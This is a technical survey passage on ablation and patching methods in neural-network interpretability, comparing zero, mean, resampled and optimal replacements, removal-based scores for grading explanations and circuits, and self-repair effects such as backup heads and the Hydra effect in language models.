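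García-Carrasco and colleagues tested a model on predicting the third letter of an acronym, such as the O in "CEO" after "The Chief Executive Officer". With zero ablation, they could remove at most about 20% of the model before its accuracy collapsed, and the results varied from run to run. With mean ablation, they made the model 33% smaller, keeping all the MLPs but only two attention heads, and its accuracy was 100%. They think zeros do more damage because they are more likely to push later components off-distribution. The remaining components evidently still depended on the average output of the removed ones, but not on how that output varied from input to input.

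Causal scrubbing, a method for testing hypotheses about how a network works, replaces activations with ones from other inputs instead of zeros or means. The researcher states which components matter and what information they carry. For each activation, the method then picks an input that should give an equivalent one if the hypothesis is right. For a component that supposedly doesn't matter, it picks an input at random. If performance drops, the hypothesis is incomplete.

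There are three arguments for using random activations rather than constants in such a test. A constant may be a value the component never has, like the mean of 0.5 for h2, which is always 0 or 1. A constant can also shift every output in the same direction. An upward shift, for example, will look like damage if the model's outputs were already too high and like an improvement if they were too low. Finally, a network may use a backup to compensate for a component that sends no signal, but be unable to compensate for one that sends the wrong signal. Zero or mean ablation would then make an important component look irrelevant, while a random activation would show that it matters.

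The severity of resampling is useful for rejecting a claim that a component is irrelevant, but it is a drawback when measuring how much the component contributes, because some of the damage comes from the wrong signal that resampling inserts. How wrong that signal is depends on the dataset. Li and Janson found that resampling did relatively little damage on prompts about the years of a war, which all follow one template, and much more on the two-name task, where a random prompt may have different words at almost every position.

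### Noise or a different name

A researcher can corrupt a prompt for patching by adding noise to the important words or swapping them for others. Zhang and Nanda compared both methods. For factual recall, they collected 145 pairs of prompts that GPT-2 XL answers well, giving the right answer an average probability of 49%. Each prompt served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted version of its partner. For the noise method, they added noise to the whole subject, at the strength Meng and colleagues had used. For the two-name task, they added noise to the second appearance of the repeated name.

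Zhang and Nanda found a weaker middle-layer peak with swaps than with noise, and they recommend swapping. A swapped prompt is an ordinary sentence with its own right answer, so the researcher can measure how far the model moves from one answer to the other. Noise produces vectors that don't correspond to any word, and the result depends on how strong the noise is. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with only slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the right completion.

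The comparison doesn't settle which map of the network is right, because the two corruptions remove different information. Swapping one landmark for another changes which landmark the prompt names, but noise can also hide that the subject is a landmark at all. So some of the middle-layer peak may reflect information that the swapped prompts shared, and some may be an effect of the noise itself.

### Deletion and spoofing

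Replacing an activation can harm a network in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. In deletion, later components lose information they were using, while in spoofing, the replacement gives them false information. The false information may make the network treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with other components' outputs and produce a state unlike any in training.

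Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs and two labels, and relies entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. If the component's information disappeared without being replaced, the classifier could do no better than give each label a probability of 50%. The loss, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output, would be log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the activation from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite, even though the component normally produces both activations.

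Li and Janson think that, inside a network, this distinction is more useful than the usual question of whether a state is off-distribution. The other neurons in a layer nearly determine the value of any one neuron, so almost every intervention creates a combination of values that never otherwise occurs, though it is often harmless. The classifier also shows that an entirely normal state can still be misleading.

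### The constant that does the least damage

To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done at a task without component A. "Without" means total ablation, so the replacement must be independent of the current input. They measure the damage as the average loss between the altered output and the original one,

Δ = E[L(M_A(X, A), M(X))],

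where M(X) is the model's normal output and M_A(X, A) is its output when A replaces the component's activation. Optimal ablation uses the constant that makes this loss smallest:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))].

No other total ablation can do less damage. Let g(a) be the average loss when the replacement is the constant a. Any other total ablation draws its replacement A from some distribution that doesn't depend on the input, so its loss is the average of g(A) over that distribution. This average can't be smaller than g(a*), the smallest value of g, so Δ_opt ≤ Δ. The proof covers zero, mean and resample ablation.

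Li and Janson conclude that any loss above Δ_opt must come from spoofing, since a* does less damage without giving the network any more information about the input. a* has no formula, so they search for it by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean.

Li and Janson tested the method on each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs, using the two-name task. The table compares it with other replacements. The middle column gives the optimal loss as a percentage of each method's loss, for the median component. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matches the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which they regard as the best of the earlier measures.

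| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

On this account, spoofing caused most of the damage that earlier studies measured when they substituted zeros, means or random activations. For the median component, counterfactual ablation did about as little damage as the optimal constant, but its average loss was eight times as high. A few components must account for the difference, probably the ones that carry names, because the counterfactual prompts replace those names with new ones.

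Li and Janson found a similar result for whole circuits. They searched for circuits of 1,000 connections that best preserve the model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. With optimal constants, the loss was 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling. Optimal constants also narrowed the gap between the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand and those found by computer search. With the other replacements, the search found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% less loss than the manual circuit, but with optimal constants the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less.

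Li and Janson also repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, replacing the noise on the subject's tokens with a constant. The model gave the right answer a probability of 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant, so the noise had left part of the subject's identity in place. The constant also produced a sharper map. Restoring the attention outputs of layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest recovery with noise was 20.2%. For groups of layers centred on 15 to 23, the average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant. Li and Janson trained the constants to make restoration work as well as possible, which may explain the higher peak but not the lower values elsewhere.

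### Is the least damaging constant the right one?

The two-input example shows what optimal ablation does and doesn't remove. Replace h2 with a constant a between 0 and 1. At (0, 0) the output becomes a instead of 0, and at (1, 1) it becomes 4 − 2a instead of 2. The mean squared error over the data is therefore

½[a² + 4(1 − a)²],

which is smallest at a = 0.8.

| Replacement for h2 | Output at (0, 0) | Output at (1, 1) | Mean squared error |
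|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Resampled | 0 or 1 | 4 or 2 | 1.25 |
| Mean, 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.625 |
| Optimal constant, 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Value consistent with h1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

By Li and Janson's reasoning, at least 1.6 of the 2 that zero ablation measures is spoofing. Some of the remaining 0.4 is also spoofing, because at (1, 1) the optimal constant still leaves h1 larger than h2, so the term 3·max(0, h1 − h2) adds 0.6 to the output even though it is zero on all the data. In the plain sum g, which lacks that term, the best constant has an error of 0.25. Li and Janson accept that their method can't remove all spoofing, because every value of a component may give the network information.

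The best constant for g is 0.5, the mean. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant whenever the error is squared and the rest of the network is linear in the component's value. Mean ablation is therefore a reasonable shortcut for nearly linear parts of a network, but it can be a poor one elsewhere.

Replacing h2 with the value consistent with h1 does no damage, but only because it restores h2. The 0 means that h2 carries no information beyond what is in h1, and the 0.4 means that this network, with its current weights, can't make up for the loss of h2.

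The optimal constant also depends on the data. If (1, 1) made up 90% of the inputs, the best value for h2 would be about 0.97. A constant can carry information about a task even if it carries none about any particular prompt. If the right answer to every prompt were "Rome", gradient descent could find a constant that pushes the model towards "Rome", and a component that normally computes the answer would look unnecessary.

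Li and Janson acknowledge the related problem that the search for a good constant may activate a mechanism the network doesn't normally rely on for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because a network that kept many spare mechanisms would waste capacity. But Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small, which is a reason to be cautious about this argument.

A small optimal loss is therefore good evidence that the network can do the task with the component held constant, but weaker evidence that the component does nothing in normal operation. Optimal ablation is also the wrong method for predicting the effect of deleting a head. It can preserve the head's constant contribution, which holds no information about the input, whereas deleting the head removes that contribution too.

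The main practical advantage of optimal ablation is that it needs no matching prompts. Counterfactual ablation works best when two prompts have the same words in nearly every position. This is easy to arrange when only a name changes, but much harder in a study of the word "not", because adding it to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position. For circuits, Li and Janson used the same constant for a component at every position after the start of the prompt, so the method can run on ordinary text.

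### A different question for each replacement

Much of the disagreement goes away once researchers say what they want to know, because each replacement answers a different question:

| Replacement | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Zero | What would the network do if this part contributed nothing, not even a constant? |
| Fixed baseline | Why did the model give this output and not the one it gives for the baseline? |
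| Mean | How much does the output depend on this part differing from its average? |
| Marginal or resampled value | What does the network do when this part has a real value that is unrelated to the current input? |
| Conditional value | What does this part reveal about the output that the remaining parts don't? |
| Counterfactual activation | Which parts explain why the network answers these two prompts differently? |
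| Optimal constant | How well could this network do the task if this part told it nothing about the current input? |

The best replacement depends on the question. A marginal value or a baseline suits a refused loan applicant who wants to know what the bank's model does with the numbers on the form. A conditional value is more useful to a regulator looking for hidden bias. Someone testing a claim that a head is irrelevant should try a random activation, since it shouldn't affect the result if the claim is true. For a researcher ranking heads by how much a task needs them, a random activation would mix the heads' importance with the harm done by false signals. An optimal constant would reduce that harm.

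## Can removal also be used to grade explanations?

A researcher who tries several methods and replacement values often gets several different explanations of one prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers can't check these explanations against a correct one, because producing it would require already knowing how the network reaches its outputs. Instead, they have proposed many automatic tests. *Unifying VXAI* found 362 publications that introduce or use such tests and sorted the tests into 41 groups.

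Human judgement is a poor test of whether an explanation is correct. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If people draw a box around the car and grade each heatmap by how well it matches the box, a heatmap that highlights the road will get a bad grade even if the network relied on the road. The paper proposes removing the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and measuring how the output changes. Circuit researchers also grade their explanations by removal, usually by ablating everything outside the circuit.

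### Deletion and insertion scores

To compute the deletion score, a program starts with the whole picture, removes pixels from the highest ranked down, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. The score is the area under this probability curve. A low score is good because it means the probability fell quickly when the program removed the top-ranked pixels. For the insertion score, the program starts with a blank or blurred picture and restores pixels in the same order, so a high score is good.

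Both scores require a replacement value, and Petsiuk and colleagues chose a different one for each. They noticed that restoring an oval region onto a plain canvas could make a classifier predict "balloon", so for insertion they started from a blurred picture, which has no sharp edges. The blurred start also gave every method a higher score. For deletion they used a constant colour, because blurring small regions leaves too much of the object recognisable.

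The two-input example at (1, 1), with zeros as the replacement, has only two possible rankings. Its scores are sums over the steps instead of areas.

| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Deletion score | Outputs during insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 first | 1, 0 | 1 | 4, 2 | 6 |
| x2 first | 4, 0 | 4 | 1, 2 | 3 |

Both scores are better when x1 comes first, which is how the Shapley values computed with zeros rank the inputs (2.5 and −0.5). But 4 of this ranking's 6 insertion points come from (1, 0), which never occurs in the data. If the test removes inputs by conditional averaging instead, the two rankings tie, each with a deletion score of 3 and an insertion score of 4. This matches the conditional Shapley values, which are both 0.5. So the result of each test agrees with the explanation that removed inputs in the same way.

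### Choosing the winner by choosing the mask

Covert and colleagues demonstrated this circularity on MNIST, a set of pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a 14-layer convolutional network and explained its loss with 25 methods, made by combining five ways of removing pixels with five ways of summarising the effects. They computed deletion and insertion scores for 100 digits, hiding pixels in three ways. They recorded the loss instead of the probability, so a high deletion score is good here.

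These are the deletion scores for three of the Shapley explanations:

| How the test hides pixels | Explanation built with zeros | With marginal averaging | With a surrogate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.286 | 6.797 | 4.443 |
| Surrogate model | 0.466 | 1.451 | 3.151 |
| Model trained with pixels missing | 0.690 | 1.781 | 3.728 |

The explanation built with zeros easily did best when the test hid pixels with zeros, but the order reversed when the test used the surrogate. Insertion showed a similar pattern, although when the test used zeros, the explanation built by marginal averaging did about as well as the one built with zeros.

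None of the explanations used the model in the last row, but that model, like the surrogate, approximates conditional averaging. Covert and colleagues therefore say that this test still favours one family of methods and that, like ROAR, it measures the information in the chosen pixels instead of how the original network uses them.

A test can also miss the same features as the explanation it grades. For example, the gap at the top of a handwritten 4 helps to distinguish it from a 9, but the pixels in the gap are already zero. An explanation that removes pixels by setting them to zero therefore always gives the gap a score of zero. A deletion test that uses zeros can't detect the omission, because it also leaves those pixels unchanged.

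### Eleven ways to blank out a pixel

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) studied the problem on a larger scale in *Back to the Baseline*. They computed deletion and insertion scores for 14,000 explanations of a ResNet-50's predictions on ImageNet photographs, using 11 replacements, which they call baselines. Some were single colours, such as black or the dataset's average. Others were random noise, pixels shuffled within the picture, or pictures with their spatial frequencies scrambled.

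The deletion score's ranking of attribution methods changed greatly with the baseline, so a researcher could make a favoured method look better by choosing a suitable baseline. The insertion score's ranking was much more stable. To find out why, Picard and colleagues measured how far each partly blanked picture was from the training data, using the distance to the nearest training example in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from off-distribution pictures. Most of the deletion score came from early steps, when the picture was still nearly intact.

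They conclude that insertion mainly gives high scores to methods that bring the picture back towards the training distribution in the fewest steps. If so, the stable ranking reflects how the network handles unusual pictures, and agreement across baselines isn't evidence that the ranking is right. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, had already recommended deletion over insertion because it tests pictures close to the original. They also noted that insertion favours spread-out heatmaps and that their own method did best on deletion, so they had a stake in the choice.

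The baseline matters even for a linear model. Suppose the output is w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + b. Replacing feature i with zero lowers the output by w_i·x_i. Each removed feature stays missing at every later step, so removing features in decreasing order of w_i·x_i gives the lowest deletion score. Picard and colleagues show that occlusion, RISE, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input all produce this order, so all four achieve the lowest score.

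The paper's second proof concerns a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of replacing it with zero. The average change in output is then w_i/2, which doesn't depend on x_i, so the best order depends only on the weights. The paper concludes that the best method is saliency, which ranks features by their gradient, w_i. That order is backwards, because a good deletion score has to be low and the noise is positive on average, so perturbing the features with the largest weights first raises the output. The broader conclusion still holds, because the best ranking changes with the baseline.

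The same reasoning applies to any fixed replacement r_i, with the best order given by w_i·(x_i − r_i). Take the model 3·x1 + 2·x2 at the point (1, 2). If both replacements are zero, removing x2 first gives a deletion score of 3, which is better than the 4 from removing x1 first. If the replacements are 0 for x1 and 1.5 for x2, removing x1 first is better, with a score of 7 compared with 9. Occlusion gives the better order in both cases if it uses the same replacements as the test.

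Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a more stable measure. Picard and colleagues tried this with ten baselines, and the rankings still changed. On a vision transformer, deletion was as unreliable as on the ResNet, and insertion was also somewhat unstable.

### Looking for a better baseline

Picard and colleagues want a baseline that removes the information in the covered region without pushing the picture off-distribution. They found that existing baselines that removed more information, measured by how far they reduced the network's logits, also pushed the picture further off-distribution. Some baselines that look empty to a person still carry information for a network. When the whole picture was just the baseline, the ResNet still confidently predicted a class for most of the baselines.

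Filling the gap with a generative model doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A good explanation ranks the snow first, so the test removes it. The generative model then fills the gap with snow again, because the rest of the image shows a dog outdoors in winter. The classifier's output barely changes, and the correct explanation gets a bad score. In another of their examples, one explanation selected random pixels and another selected a coherent region, but the generative model rebuilt much the same picture after both removals, so the deletion scores were the same.

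They propose computing a separate baseline for each network. A program starts with an image that has the same mix of spatial frequencies as an average photograph, then adjusts it until the activations just before the network's final layer are as close to zero as possible. The output then depends only on the final layer's biases. The resulting images look very different for different networks. In the tests, this baseline removed more information than existing baselines while keeping pictures closer to the training data.

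The result is promising, but it follows partly from the baseline's design. The image is made to suppress the last activations, so it should do well on a measure based on the logits. Most pictures in a deletion test also mix the photograph with the baseline, and the mixture can be off-distribution even if the baseline isn't. The experiments show that the new baseline balances the two goals better, but not that it ranks explanations more correctly.

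### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Circuit researchers usually grade a circuit by three criteria from Wang and colleagues' study of the two-name task. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit. To compute F(C), they ablate everything outside C.

- **Faithfulness:** F(C) is close to F(M).
- **Completeness:** F(C without K) is close to F(M without K) for every set K of the circuit's components.
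- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there is some set K for which removing v from "C without K" changes F substantially.

The completeness test detects circuits that leave out part of the mechanism. If the full model has backup heads and the circuit omits them, the two may perform alike until the main heads are removed from both. Minimality is also necessary because the full model would otherwise count as a perfectly faithful and complete circuit without explaining anything.

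Faithfulness resembles the insertion score, since both keep only the chosen parts and ask whether the behaviour survives. Ablating the circuit itself resembles the deletion score. Researchers often report faithfulness as a share of the full model's performance,

F(C) / F(M) × 100%,

which gave the 87% for the two-name circuit.

The percentage can fall outside the range from 0 to 100. In the two-input example, a circuit that keeps h1 and sets h2 to zero outputs 4 at (1, 1), where the full network outputs 2, so its faithfulness is 200%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48 on a scale where 1 matches the full model. Ablation can produce such a score by removing components that normally lower the output. A reduced model can also score well by computing the answer in a way that the full model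 doesn't.

### The ablation helps define the task

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much these scores depend on how the experiment is set up. They list six choices: how finely to divide the model; whether to ablate components, single connections or whole paths; what value to insert; which token positions to change; whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the model. Seven well-known studies, including those led by Wang, Meng and Conmy, each used a different combination.

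The last two choices alone give four tests:

| Start with | Change | A good circuit should |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | Corrupt the circuit | Break the behaviour |
| Corrupted run | Restore the circuit | Bring the behaviour back |
| Clean run | Corrupt everything else | Preserve the behaviour |
| Corrupted run | Restore everything else | Leave the behaviour broken |

The two middle tests both compare the circuit with the full model, but they aren't equally strict. When a researcher restores the circuit's activations in a corrupted run, information from those activations can also travel along connections outside the circuit. Corrupting every connection outside the circuit prevents this.

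Miller and colleagues applied such variations to the two-name circuit and two others, and found that small, reasonable-looking changes often altered the faithfulness scores significantly. For the two-name task, Wang and colleagues had described a circuit of specific connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, so the score also covered connections outside the circuit.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation helps determine what task the circuit has to perform, which is a stronger claim than that the measurements are noisy. Wang and colleagues' template means leave the grammar in place, so their circuit only has to work out which name is right. Zero ablation removes the grammar too, so the circuit also has to supply it. A circuit can therefore pass one test and fail the other without contradiction.

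The choice of prompts also matters. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits for several versions of the two-name task in GPT-2 and tested each circuit on the other versions. When attribution patching was used to find circuits with 5% of the connections, the circuit from the standard two-person sentences had a faithfulness of only 0.07 on those sentences, while one from a version about letters scored 0.42 on them. Several scores were negative, which means the remaining connections pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Some of this may be because the circuits were small and attribution patching is a rough approximation.

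### Necessary but not specific

A circuit can pass a removal test because the model needs its components for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this on six tasks, including addition, the two-name task and science questions, with five language models of up to 4 billion parameters. (This is Michael Li. Maximilian Li co-wrote the work on optimal ablation.)

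For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they found the most important 10% of the model's components. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these lists. They then ablated the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. For comparison, they ablated a random set from outside the circuit with the same numbers of heads and MLPs. Their measure of necessity is

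(accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy.

To measure specificity, they also ablated the circuits of the other five tasks. The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average drop when another task's circuit is ablated.

They repeated everything with individual MLP neurons in place of heads and whole MLPs, with two ways of finding circuits, and with both zero and mean ablation. The averages were:

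| Parts, and method of finding them | Necessity, zero / mean | Specificity gap in points, zero / mean |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, integrated gradients | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.7 / 1.6 |
| Heads and MLPs, relevance patching | 0.11 / 0.14 | 5.4 / 6.9 |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 0.49 / 0.49 | 29.4 / 36.1 |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 0.50 / 0.45 | 26.8 / 30.7 |

(Relevance patching is another fast approximation to activation patching, with modified rules for passing the signal back through the network.)

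The top row is the most troubling because ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. Ablating the task's own circuit did far more damage than ablating a random set, which would normally count as strong evidence for the circuit. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 were MLPs.

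Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few of their neurons recurred across examples of a task. With integrated gradients, the median task circuit covered only 3.9% of the neurons that mattered for a given example, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLPs. The two-name task was an exception to the general result, because ablating its neuron circuit didn't reduce accuracy.

The necessity test also did not identify a unique circuit. For the same task, the two search methods found circuits of heads and MLPs that shared only 23% of their combined components. By comparison, the circuits found with integrated gradients for two different tasks shared 56%.

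The main findings hold under both zero and mean ablation, unlike the faithfulness scores that Miller and colleagues examined. One likely reason is that Li and Subramani compare two ablations that use the same kind of replacement, so much of the general harm from ablation cancels out. They didn't test resampled or optimal replacements, and zeros and means are both constants, so the agreement covers only some of the possible replacements.

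### Keeping the same number of words

A comparison can also be unfair because one explanation removes more than another. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this fault in two scores for GPT-type language models, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The scores were meant to avoid the unnatural text that results from deleting all the top-ranked words, so they remove words at random by setting their vectors to zero. For sufficiency, each word's attribution, between 0 and 1, is the probability of keeping it, and the score is high if the model's next-word probabilities stay close to the original. For comprehensiveness, the attribution is the probability of removing the word, and the score is high if the next-word probabilities change a lot.

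A method that gives generally high scores keeps more words, whether or not they are the right ones. On film reviews, with a Llama model, the original sufficiency score gave these results:

| Method | Expected number of words kept | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
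| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |

Random scores beat every established method in the test. Only Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, did better than random, and it also kept far more words than the others.

Their correction raises every score s_i to a power α, chosen so that the average of s_i^α over the text equals a target π. Every method therefore keeps the same expected share of the words. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve. With this correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both language models, as they should, when results were averaged over five datasets.

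The correction helped less with comprehensiveness. On one model, random scores still did better on average than attention weights, value zeroing and a method called ReAGent, and on the other they did better than two gradient methods. Even on sufficiency, most methods beat random scores only when more than about half the words were kept. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need context to do the task or because the methods rank the top words badly. They also acknowledge that text with zeroed word vectors may be unlike anything the model normally processes. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but they designed it to produce the kind of score distribution that does well on these tests.

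### What a removal score can compare

Removal scores for two rankings of the same parts are comparable if both tests use the same network and inputs, remove the same amount in the same way, and record the same output. The ranking with the better score then better predicts the effects of that kind of removal. Someone who plans to shrink a network by replacing attention heads with their mean outputs can use such a score directly, because the test performs the same operation.

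Removal tests can also compare ways of summarising effects when the removal method is fixed. In the MNIST experiment, the deletion score was 10.286 for Shapley values, 5.636 for Banzhaf values and 4.797 for removing one pixel at a time. Both the explanations and the test replaced removed pixels with zeros, so the differences can't come from mismatched replacement values. They may still reflect the design of the test, because a deletion curve passes through sets of every size and the Shapley value gives every size equal weight.

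Comparing explanations built with different replacement values is harder. Scoring best under zeros, averages and a surrogate is more convincing than scoring best under only one of them, which may just mean that the explanation was built with the same replacement the test uses. Even so, Picard and colleagues' insertion results show that a stable ranking can still be misleading. Scores also aren't comparable across replacements. The 10.286 and the 3.151 in the MNIST table come from different masks, so the larger number doesn't indicate a better explanation. Likewise, a faithfulness of 87% under mean ablation isn't comparable with 60% under resampling.

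Controls make any of these comparisons more informative. Removing a random set of the same size shows how much damage to expect from removal alone, and removing another task's circuit shows whether the damage is specific to the circuit being tested. For heatmaps, the control should also be similar in shape to the region being hidden, because hiding one solid rectangle did far more damage in the retraining experiments than hiding scattered pixels.

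*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist to get researchers to state the assumptions behind their attributions. Reporting the replacement value lets readers interpret a score, but they can't use the score to tell whether that value was right, because the researcher had to choose it before running the test.

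## If removing a part changes nothing, is the part unimportant?

A removal test can mislead even if the replacement value is beyond dispute, because another part of the network may do the same job as the removed part. Two very small networks show the problem when removal means setting an input to zero. One outputs the larger of its two inputs, y = max(x1, x2), and the other outputs the smaller, y = min(x1, x2). At the input (1, 1), both output 1.

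| | max(x1, x2) | min(x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|
| Output without x1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output without x2 | 1 | 0 |
| Output without either | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the two single effects | 0 | 2 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each input | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the max network, the output stays the same if either input is removed but changes completely if both are. A researcher who tested the inputs one at a time would conclude that the output depends on neither. In the min network, each input seems to account for the whole output, so the individual effects add up to twice the total. The Shapley value corrects both errors because it also counts what an input adds when the other is missing. But it gives the inputs the same scores in both networks, so the scores don't show whether either input is enough on its own or both are needed.

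Conditional removal of one input alone also has no effect when the inputs duplicate each other in the data, as in the two-input example. With max, replacing one input with zero has no effect instead because of how the network combines its inputs.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues encountered this problem when studying how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. To check whether they had found all the name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output, they mean-ablated the three they knew of at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

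They repeated their path patching search in the damaged model and picked the eight heads that now had the most direct influence on the output. They called these heads backup name movers. Four of them behaved much like name movers even before the ablation. Two copied both names equally, and the other two copied the subject's name.

The max network isn't a good model of this, because both of its inputs always supply the answer. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes two other simple networks in which removal has no effect. Both compute y = x + b, where x normally equals the network's input u, and b is a later component that can read both x and u.

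- **Self-repair:** b is 0 while x equals u, and becomes u if x takes any other value. Setting x to zero leaves the output at u.
- **Erasure:** b is always −x. The output is 0 with or without x.

In the self-repair network, x normally produces the whole output, and b is inactive until someone intervenes. In the erasure network, x is active but b always cancels its effect. Ablating x leaves the output unchanged in both networks.

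*Copy Suppression* (2023) found something like erasure in the two-name task. The two heads that normally lower the correct name's score have less to suppress once the name movers are removed. These two heads account for 39% of the self-repair, and the backup heads work by a different mechanism.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter relative of Chinchilla, on 1,209 prompts that ask for facts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's output directly adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on a different prompt, averaged over 15 such replacements.

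"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect on the answer. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than it had in the intact model. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

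Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it could still contribute in GPT-2.

### Repair without a repairer

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers and special prompts to single heads and ordinary text. They ran several families of models, using a million tokens for many of them, and defined

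self-repair = (change in the right token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect).

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head raised the logit.

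Part of the effect comes from LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length before the model computes the logits. In a simplified case, suppose the final vector is (4, 3), the right answer's logit is the first coordinate divided by the vector's length, and one head supplied 2 of the 4. The length is 5, so the logit is 0.8 and the head's direct effect is 2/5, or 0.4. Without the head, the vector is (2, 3), its length is about 3.61, and the logit is about 0.55. Removing the head therefore lowers the logit by about 0.25 instead of 0.4, even though the other components' outputs are unchanged.

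Rushing and Nanda measured how ablating one head of Pythia-160M changed LayerNorm's divisor, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was greatest. Resample ablation shrank the divisor on 91% of those tokens, mean ablation on 99%, and zero ablation on all of them. They estimate LayerNorm's share at around 30% and treat this as a rough indication, but they describe it in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as an upper estimate of LayerNorm's share of self-repair.

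Individual neurons are another cause. Suppose an early head adds 1 to the right answer's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last layer compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons responsible varied between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

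In the neuron example, it's debatable whether anything has been repaired. The head's net contribution in the intact network was 0.3, and the ablation measured it correctly. The direct effect of 1 was misleading because it left out the neuron's response.

### A property of the network or a product of the ablation?

Rushing and Nanda at first thought self-repair was a purposeful behavior. The LayerNorm result made them doubt this, and they suggest that many cases may be uninteresting side effects of putting the model in a state that no input could produce. McGrath and colleagues also found it puzzling that a network would use parameters to survive damage that never occurs in normal use. They conjecture that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would favor robustness, but they didn't test this.

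There is better evidence that the backup heads really can move names. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads do so on some ordinary text without ablation, and that they start doing so in the two-name task when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. One explanation is that each layer corrects the errors that remain in the residual stream, so a later head can do a job that an early head failed to do. But Rushing and Nanda's impression is that later heads don't make up for the loss of some heads, such as induction heads.

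Later work found that layers correct one another even without any intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern is absent early in training and develops as training continues.

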